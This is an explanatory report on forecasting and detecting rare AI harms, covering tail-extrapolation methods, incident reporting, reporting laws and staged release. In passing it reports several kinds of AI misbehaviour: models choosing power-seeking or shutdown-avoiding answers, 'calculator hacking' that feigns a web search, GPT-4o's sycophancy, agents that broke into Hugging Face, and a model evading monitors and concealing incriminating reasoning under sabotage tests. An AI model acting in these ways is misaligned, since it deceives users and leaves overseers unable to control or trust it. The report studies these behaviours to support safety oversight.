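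Angell and colleagues went further and estimated the chance of *any* answer that a grading model classified as harmful. They altered the tested model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then used importance sampling to correct for this. With 500 answers they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, although the method requires access to the model's parameters. They also used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among held-back queries. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the held-back set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. They had also split 25 rewordings of each request at random between the two sets, so most of the held-back queries were rewordings of requests in the test set.

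Jones and colleagues also tested their method on misaligned behaviour. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and used them when asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The method's average error rose to 0.19 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice the likelier one, which are the questions for which a developer needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

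They also tested whether forecasts could help with red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures. With a fixed budget, a red team could buy many attack queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever option won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further ahead they reached.

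Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating to about 10,000 times as many queries as forecasting from 1,000 to 90,000. Jones and colleagues think their method could work at that scale, but checking it would take around a billion queries, which they call prohibitively expensive. A developer who uses extrapolation to avoid the sample sizes required by the rule of three must therefore trust the forecast at a scale where nobody has checked it.

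### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on requests from real users. They took prompts labeled toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

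Their analysis divides the error into three parts. One is chance, because the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next even if the true tail is perfectly straight. Another is the usual way of plotting the scores, which makes forecasts too high on average when there are only ten points. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues, who found that about two-thirds of their worst-query forecasts were too high.

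Another part of the forecast error comes from curvature in the tail. The maximum of a sample from a normal distribution approaches a Gumbel distribution as the sample grows, but at any finite sample size the tail is still curved on this plot. Extending a straight line from it therefore gives forecasts that are too high, while a heavier tail makes them too low.

The last part matters most for catastrophic harm. Some kinds of query may be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that comes up once in 100 million and makes a model likely to comply with a forbidden request. In a test of a million prompts, the ten highest scores would probably all come from ordinary queries. If ordinary queries provide little information about the rare kind, no method that uses only ordinary queries can predict it.

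Failures seem to cluster in this way, at least in arithmetic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that in computer-generated variations on school maths problems, a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates in several models. Once testers have found such a cluster, they can estimate a low error rate with less testing, but a small test that misses it is more misleading than it would be if failures were spread evenly.

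The forecast error can change direction, so a developer can't correct for it by always adding the same safety margin. When Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the offensive-word test on one small model with a broader set of prompts, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average and forecasts from 25,000 were too high. They suspect that the scores were approaching a ceiling that the line did not account for, but a further check did not confirm this.

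They propose training the model until the line fits. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. Their first attempt on real prompts left the models replying mostly with asterisks, but a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and kept nearly all ordinary replies normal. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

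Another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to work in stages instead of extrapolating. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, generated similar prompts, and repeated the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, five rounds reach a one in 100,000 event. The researchers needed as few as 200 model responses to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. However, a mathematical procedure generated the prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

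### Whether test queries resemble real ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. This was true in their experiments because a single AI model wrote both. A developer with an existing product can come close by using past conversations as test queries.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI predicted how often unreleased models would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, had the unreleased model write a new one, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour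 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real product. Changes in what users asked contributed much less, and without the software differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

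These results are good evidence that last month's conversations can stand in for next month's when the new model resembles the old one. They are weaker evidence for a model with new abilities, because people will ask it for things they never asked its predecessor. Williams and colleagues share this reservation, and note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but oversampling would also miss a danger that no past conversation could trigger.

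Jones and colleagues also assume that people who misuse the model don't change their queries in response to its refusals, but real attackers do. Even when Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguard, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

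### From a rare output to a rare harm

All these methods require specifying the bad behaviour in advance and having a reliable way to recognise it. Williams and colleagues partly relax the first requirement by having an AI system search the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. This search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

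Harmful behaviour is harder to recognise reliably when it is rarer. Suppose a grading model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. That hardly matters in an ordinary test, but if a perfectly safe model answers each request 10,000 times, the grader will flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests. The grader can also miss harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

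Even a perfect grader would only count outputs, and whether an output leads to harm depends on who receives it and what they do next. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous instructions once in 10 million queries and answers a billion queries a day. About 36,500 people a year would receive such instructions. If one recipient in a million goes on to cause a catastrophe, there would be one about every 27 years, but if one in 1,000 does, there would be one about every ten days. The elicitation probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which rate is right.

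Counting outputs can exaggerate the danger, because an answer that contains the right key term may be wrong in other respects or may only repeat what is in any textbook. It can also understate the danger, because the people most intent on harm are the most likely to keep asking. If a query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who repeats it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting an answer. Someone may also get what they need from a long series of ordinary technical questions, none of which a grader would flag.

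A model's output can cause harm more directly when the model acts as an agent, since the output may be a command that deletes files or sends data. Testers need a realistic setting for such a model, but running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the software's responses, using the original code and records of past sessions. An AI judge that compared real and simulated coding sessions did no better than chance at identifying the real ones. However, the sessions came from everyday work by OpenAI's employees, and a simulator built from everyday work may be least accurate in the unusual circumstances where a rare and damaging action would occur.

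## How incident reports become a detected hazard

Once a model is in public use, nobody has to simulate what people will ask it. But a harm can still go unrecognised for a long time. Someone must notice it, connect it with the AI system and report it. Someone else must then see that several reports describe the same problem, and act on it. The detection delay is the time between the first harmful event and the recognition that the product poses a hazard.

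### Following one harm

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells people to take too much of a common heart drug. (The figures here are invented.) Half of the people it harms become ill enough for someone to notice, while the rest feel tired and blame their age. Someone connects the illness with the chatbot in only one in five of the noticed cases, because few doctors ask where a patient got the advice. One in ten of the people who make the connection reports it to a body that collects such incidents. An analyst there groups half of the reports with similar ones and files the rest under headings such as "medication error", where nobody looks for a faulty chatbot.

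| Step | Chance of passing it | Cases left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | – | 1,000 |
| Someone notices it | 50% | 500 |
| Someone connects it with the chatbot | 20% | 100 |
| That person reports it | 10% | 10 |
| An analyst groups it with similar reports | 50% | 5 |

These chances multiply to 0.5%, so only one harmful event in 200 produces a report that counts. If the regulator investigates after three matching reports, the chatbot will have harmed about 600 people on average by then. The chance of three matching reports reaches 95% only after it has harmed about 1,260.

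If a share q of harmful events leads to a report, it takes k/q events on average to produce k reports. A 95% chance of at least one report takes about 3/q events, which is the rule of three again, applied to harmful events instead of uses.

Doubling the chance at any step halves the number of people harmed before the regulator investigates, but some steps have more room for improvement. Even if someone noticed every case, the 600 would fall only to 300. If everyone who made the connection reported it, the 600 would fall to 60. But if the chance at any step is zero, no number of cases will produce a report, as would happen if nobody ever noticed the harm among people who live alone.

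The delay also depends on how often the harm occurs. In a service with a billion uses a day, a harm that occurs once in 10 million uses would reach 600 cases in six days, while one that occurs once in a trillion uses would take more than 1,600 years. Even if every case produced a report, the regulator would wait about eight years for the third report of the rarer harm.

Acting on the first report would be quicker but would mean investigating many false alarms. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that one person's bad experience does not necessarily reveal a fault in the system. They argue that it takes many similar reports to justify action.

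Waiting for several reports does not help if the first event is the catastrophe. Incident reporting can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller events with the same cause happen first and someone recognises them.

### What drug and vaccine reports have caught

Most harms from medicines are never reported to a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) and found that, in the typical study, an estimated 94% of reactions went unreported. Reporting also varies greatly by type of harm. Rosenthal and Chen (1995) estimated that the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the main American system for passive surveillance of vaccines, received reports of about 72% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but of fewer than 1% of rashes after measles vaccination. A regulator therefore can't estimate the true number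 of cases by multiplying every count of reports by the same factor.

Passive surveillance has nevertheless caught harms that trials missed. RotaShield was a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. It caused intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it, in about one infant in 10,000. The trials before approval had recorded five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 given a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The vaccine went on sale in the United States in 1998 with the condition listed on its label as a possible reaction.

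By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of the condition, and in 12 of them the illness had begun within a week of a dose. About one American infant in 2,000 developed the condition each year, so about 15 would have developed it by coincidence within a week of the 1.5 million doses given so far. But many cases are never reported to VAERS, so it should have received far fewer than 15 reports of coincidental cases, and 12 looked like too many. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs VAERS with the FDA, recommended suspending the vaccine that month. Researchers confirmed the link from medical records, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Companies then tested the next two rotavirus vaccines in trials of more than 60,000 infants each, because they now knew which harm to look for and how rare it might be.

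On 13 April 2021, about six weeks after Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine was authorised, the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing its use because of six cases of an unusual illness. Of the roughly 6.8 million people vaccinated, six women aged between 18 and 48 had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. A week before the pause, European regulators had linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. The American alert helped doctors because heparin, a usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse. The two agencies lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning.

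Six cases among 6.8 million people can reveal a hazard only if the harm is otherwise very rare. If the vaccine had caused six extra cases of a condition that affects one person in 1,000 each year, nobody would have noticed. About 260 of the 6.8 million people would have developed it in any two weeks anyway, and that total varies by about 16 from chance alone. If the condition normally affects one person in 10 million each year, the expected number in two weeks is 0.03, so six cases are very hard to dismiss as chance.

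Both vaccines caused a distinctive harm that doctors could recognise and that few other things caused at that rate. Vaccination records showed who had received a dose and when, and the agencies knew roughly how many people had been vaccinated. The harms appeared within days, which made the connection easier to suspect. Doctors who had no contact with one another saw many separate cases, so the pattern was unlikely to be one doctor's mistake. Each case was serious enough for someone to investigate, but none was a population-wide disaster.

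The overdoses in the chatbot example have almost none of these features. An overdose looks the same whether the bad advice came from a chatbot, a relative or a misread label, and the doctor has no record of what the patient asked. AI harms vary a good deal in this respect. A chatbot that started recommending one unusual poison would be much easier to catch than one that made a common mistake slightly more frequent.

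### After the signal

Reports alone rarely show whether a product caused the harm, so regulators also rely on follow-up studies they order from companies. These studies are especially important when the trials before sale were small. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, found that the new drugs approved quickly in 2008 had been tested for effectiveness in a median of 104 patients who received the drug, compared with 580 for other drugs.

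Only 31% of that year's follow-up studies were complete after five years, which may not be typical. MedShadow's *Required Postmarketing Studies For New Drugs* describes a larger analysis by Steve Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues, who found that 54% of 614 studies the FDA required in 2009 and 2010 were complete five to six years later. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports that, by the FDA's count for 2024, 35% of the requirements set in the 2018 financial year were complete and 24% were delayed.

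The most favourable figure comes from a study by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues, which Al-Faruque (2026) summarises in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. They looked at drugs approved between 2016 and 2023 and found that companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials by the end of 2023. But they counted only trials set at approval, which involved 59 of the 370 drugs in their sample, whereas the FDA's count includes other kinds of study. They also found that companies published the results of only 75% of the completed safety trials, compared with 94% of the effectiveness trials. Medicine's follow-up may be better than the 2008 figure suggests, but it still often takes years, even with a regulator that can order it.

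### What AI incident databases can count

AI has no national equivalent of VAERS. The closest public substitutes are databases that outside groups compile, mostly from news stories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes several. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions about harms and near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches news from around the world.

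These databases contain thousands of incidents, but their totals are hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three quantities: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. In symbols, the number of recorded incidents is roughly

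use × harm per use × chance of a report

If AI use doubles and journalists become 50% more likely to cover each incident, the count of reported incidents will triple even though AI is no more dangerous per use. The count could also stay level while the danger rises, if journalists lose interest.

To deal with incomplete counts, Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method from epidemiology, where researchers face the same problem. They start with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them and which harm to count. They then estimate the trend in harm separately from the trend in use. If harmful events are growing faster than use, each use has become more dangerous. Comparing two years doesn't require knowing what share of cases goes unreported, as long as that share stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no answer when experts' estimates of a quantity span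 more than a factor of 100.

They tried the method on conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, counting those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries described individual people and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the increase presumably came from the other three, which combined many people's experiences. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so much of the estimate may depend on what a developer chose to disclose. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide were also widely covered in those years, which probably made further cases more likely to reach the news.

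News-based databases over-represent dramatic, sudden events reported in English and tend to miss slow or widely spread harm. This bias may be useful for detecting catastrophic harm, because a dramatic event is unlikely to go unnoticed, although its connection with AI still can. The databases are also poor at combining small cases into evidence about one product. Dai and colleagues observe that most entries describe separate news events, which can involve any AI system. They give the example of New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, where the entry concerns what the police did and records no particular failure of the software.

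Even when the cases involve the same product, it isn't obvious how to count them. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. A drug regulator counts 15 sick infants as 15 cases, but if an AI model gives the same bad advice to 15 people, a database may record one incident, and a reader then can't tell whether the advice was an isolated error or part of a pattern.

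### Who notices a fault first

Developers can see far more than journalists. Sidhu and colleagues describe the layers of automated monitoring that many developers use. Fast filters check what users type and what the model answers, slower programs re-examine the conversations that the filters flag, and others search stored records for patterns that a single conversation would not show. This active surveillance avoids much of the loss in the invented example because it doesn't rely on victims to report harm. Developers also know how many times people used the model.

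Anthropic's Clio is designed to find patterns that nobody specified in advance. Dai and colleagues explain that it groups similar conversations into clusters and has Claude label each cluster. This may reveal an unexpected use of the model, but it is less likely to reveal that ordinary-looking advice was wrong, because the consequences usually occur after the conversation has ended.

Some evidence suggests that people still catch much of what automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) examined a large number of incidents at Microsoft and found that people, rather than monitors, detected 38.3% of those in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The generative AI services also had more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and their incidents took longer to bring under control (an average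 of 1.12 time units against 0.65). One reason for the delay was that incidents reported by people often had to be passed between teams.

These were service faults, and most had nothing to do with safety. About half were slow or degraded performance, and 36% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% were invalid outputs, the category closest to a harmful answer. Monitors can detect slow service much more easily than dangerous advice, so people may well be the first to catch more than 38.3% of safety harms. The figure also excludes any incidents that nobody detected.

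The most familiar example of users catching a fault is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues recount that the new version flattered people, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release, but it noticed when many users posted about it on social media, and it reversed the update about a week later. There was no formal reporting system, but the case shared some features with the vaccine cases: the behaviour was easy to recognise, it began on a known date, and very many people saw it independently.

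Dai and colleagues point out that the faults most likely to get attention on social media are those that affect nearly everyone and make an entertaining post. A fault that affects only people with one medical condition might never attract attention. They propose a permanent channel through which users could report a particular AI system, with someone responsible for combining the reports and acting on the result. This channel would improve the last three steps of the invented chain, from reporting to action, but only for people who already suspect the AI system.

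No single organisation sees everything, either. Signs of one problem may be spread among the developer, the firms that build on its model and the hosting companies. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can't see what happens on other people's computers. A company that does see a danger may not report it. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

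### The case for a national reporting system

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that a government reporting system could find dangers that tests miss, including rare but severe ones, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They argue that many AI failures depend on the setting in which people use a model, so testers may be unable to produce them beforehand. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they see an advantage in nobody having to name the danger in advance. Companies also know much more about their models than regulators do, and a duty to report incidents leaves them less discretion than a periodic assessment of their own risks, because an actual event triggers the report.

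Part of Gailmard and colleagues' evidence is RADAR, a project in which academic researchers and regulators have investigated suspected drug reactions since 1998. It identified reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and passive surveillance had missed, and it did so faster than the FDA alone. The FDA then issued warnings and changed labels. RADAR succeeded because researchers investigated individual cases, so it supports Gailmard and colleagues' call for outside access to the data more than it supports a duty to file forms.

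Gailmard and colleagues' argument is persuasive for harms that are rare per use but common enough each year to leave cases to investigate. It is much weaker for a harm expected once in decades, because every reporting system they survey depends on events that have already happened or nearly happened.

Like the California group, they would start with a short list of compulsory reports, limited to severe events, and leave other reports voluntary. Voluntary reporting needs incentives, since a company that admits a failure may face lawsuits and bad publicity. NASA runs a voluntary system for American aviation that keeps reports anonymous and protects the people who file them from some penalties. Gailmard and colleagues credit it with a large improvement in safety culture.

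The narrow list makes unfamiliar dangers harder to detect. Their early signs may look minor or fit no category, so reporting them would be voluntary, and under-reporting is likely to be worst when reporting is voluntary. Extending the list later helps only if the signs persist long enough for someone to notice them.

Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody will report an event they do not recognise. In the invented example, a legal duty on developers would raise the 10% chance of a report but not the 20% chance that anyone connects the illness with the chatbot.

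### What the law requires companies to report

By May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in 2027. The laws differ on whether an incident must already have caused harm before it has to be reported. American road-safety rules separately require crash reports for driverless cars.

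Under the EU's AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition leaves out near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues note. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, under Article 73, and to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, under Article 55.

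California's law, known as SB 53, covers the developers of frontier models and requires them to report any "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
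- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these covers a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. If thieves copy a model's parameters and do nothing with them for a year, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft during that year. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the attack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 would require OpenAI to report it only if it met the law's definition of deception.

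New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage.

| Law | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Yes | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
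| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | Yes, though the Code of Practice adds serious security breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, except for deception that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

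The first row reflects a postponement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU moved its duties for high-risk systems to the later dates, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. It gives them five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. Here the EU's rules for the most capable models cover some events that SB 53 leaves out.

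The reporting deadlines are short compared with the other delays in the chain. Under SB 53, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). If nobody connects an injury with a model for two years, a report made 15 days after that discovery is still on time. Sidhu and colleagues examine the European Commission's draft reporting form, which has separate entries for the date an incident began and the date it was detected. Regulators could use the difference to measure the detection delay, although the form doesn't define either date precisely.

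In Europe, the law also obliges companies to look for harm. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after sale, and the Code of Practice has a similar provision for providers of the most capable models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither prescribes a method of analysis, so two companies could look at the same data and disagree about whether harm was rising.

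A regulator must then group reports that describe the same problem. In Europe, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. If one model caused similar harm in a hiring tool in France and in a general chatbot, regulators might never connect the two reports. In California, all reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that members of the public can report there too, and the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Outside researchers will therefore have much less to search than in the FDA's public database of drug reactions.

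All of these laws depend on companies admitting what they know. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and some of the incidents may not have met the definition in SB 53. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. SB 53 offers another route for information that a company withholds, because it protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, as CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect. These whistleblowers are among the few people who could report a danger before it harms anyone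 outside the company.

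## Staged release, recall and harms that cannot be undone

After a hazard is recognised, the harm continues until the developer corrects or withdraws the product. One way to limit that harm is staged release, in which the developer gives access to a small group first and widens it if no serious problem appears.

### Staged release as a trial

A staged release works as a deployment trial if the developer decides in advance who gets access first, what to measure, and which results would stop the rollout. The first users might be employees, vetted outsiders, or a small random sample of the public. The developer can learn most about how everyone else will use the system from a random sample. Vetted users are a safer choice when the system is dangerous, but they are less representative of later users.

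OpenAI has used both kinds of group. Before it updates the model behind ChatGPT, it runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of ordinary users and looking at their ratings, preferences and usage. For models that are good at hacking, it set up a programme in February 2026 that checks users' identities. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that in April OpenAI expanded this programme from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who protect important software.

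Widening access gradually limits the harm that can follow when a stage shows no harm by chance. By the rule of three, 10,000 uses without harm are compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the system could harm about 30 people if the next stage has 100,000 uses, or 300,000 people if the developer goes straight to a billion. Each tenfold increase after a stage without harm carries the same risk of about 30 harms, whatever the size of that stage. A company might accept this risk if the harms are minor and reversible, but not if each one is an event that kills thousands of people.

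### How much harm occurs before a correction

Suppose a product harms 10 people a day. The developer takes 20 days to detect the problem and another 5 to withdraw the product, which by then has harmed 250 people. In general,

loss before correction = harm rate × (detection delay + response delay)

The basic argument for small stages is that they limit how many people are harmed. If only 1% of users had access, the harm rate would fall to one person every ten days, and two or three people would be harmed in the same 25 days, instead of 250.

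But releasing a system to fewer people may lengthen the 20-day detection delay. In the invented overdose example, one in 200 harmful events led to a report, so the chatbot harmed about 600 people before the regulator had three matching reports. A smaller release doesn't change that number. Reaching it takes about two months at 10 harms a day and about 16 years at one harm every ten days. A small stage therefore protects people during the detection delay only if the developer also monitors its users more closely. If half of all harmful events led to a report, the regulator would have three reports after about six people were harmed.

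The speed of the rollout also matters because some harms take time to appear, however closely anyone is watching. If a harm takes four weeks to become visible and the number of users doubles every week, the product will have 16 times as many users by the time the first victims notice the harm. Each stage has to last longer than this delay to protect the next group of users.

Automated monitoring can shorten both delays. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The company's automated monitor checks every use in which the model can operate software tools, and it can stop a task without waiting for a person. For actions the monitor recognises, the loss before correction may be close to zero. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and that it was less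 likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

### A correction that worked

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is a good example of a problem that was corrected late but easily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts.

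The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days and the response about two, somewhat less than the week that Dai and colleagues give.

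OpenAI could roll back the update quickly because it ran the model on its own service and still had the old version. However, its account doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, mentions 500 million weekly users. If the update had led one in a million of them each week to stop taking an essential medicine, about 350 people would have stopped in five days.

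The A/B test failed for a reason that adding more users would not have fixed. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made it more agreeable. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model that had learned to please users would do well on those ratings, so the fault could make the trial look more successful. Surrogate endpoints in drug trials can mislead in a similar way.

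OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy to its release checks, said it would let testers' doubts block a release even when the numbers looked good, and planned an extra early stage for volunteers in some cases. It also conceded that its tests would never catch everything. It expects to learn about subtle faults, such as a change in tone, from real use, but relies on extensive testing before release for the severe dangers it already knows about.

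### When correction comes too late

The formula is useful when a product causes many separate harms at a fairly steady rate, but misleading when a single event accounts for most of the loss. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills a million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, or about 2.7 a day, so the formula gives 68 deaths for a 25-day detection delay. The actual toll would be either zero or a million. Cutting the delay to one day would reduce the estimate to fewer than three deaths, but it would save nobody from the first event, because the delay starts only when that event happens.

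Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that trial and error cannot work for such risks, because nobody would have a chance to learn from the first error. Toby Ord argued the same in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and concluded that humanity must prepare for these risks without ever having experienced one.

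In this strict form, the argument applies only to disasters from which humanity could never recover. Most catastrophic harms are smaller, and a society that suffered one could learn from it, as the United States did from its drug disasters. For these harms, the objection to trial and error is that too many people would die before the lesson was learned, and the strength of that objection depends on the number of deaths.

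The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls this broader group of disasters "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for events with extreme effects that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples from outside AI include the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, both of which left survivors and led to reforms, so he doesn't need to claim that learning from such events is impossible. He argues that regulators should anticipate them, rely on several measures that are unlikely to fail together, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. He also wants regulators to keep experimenting with different rules. Trial and error may be a reasonable way to choose a reporting system, though it is a terrible way to find out whether a model can start a pandemic.

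Kolt also observes that black swans tend to arise from interactions among many systems and institutions, so there may be no single product to recall. If several companies' trading programs caused a crash by reacting to one another, withdrawing one of them might not prevent another crash.

Harm can continue after the developer withdraws a model. Suppose that in the example with 250 victims, criminals had used the model to write malicious software before the withdrawal, and that this software went on harming 10 people a day for a year. The total would rise to 3,900 victims. A faster withdrawal would have prevented the additional harm only if it came before the criminals had finished writing the software. Withdrawing the model does not remove the software from infected computers, nor would it stop an infectious disease that was already spreading.

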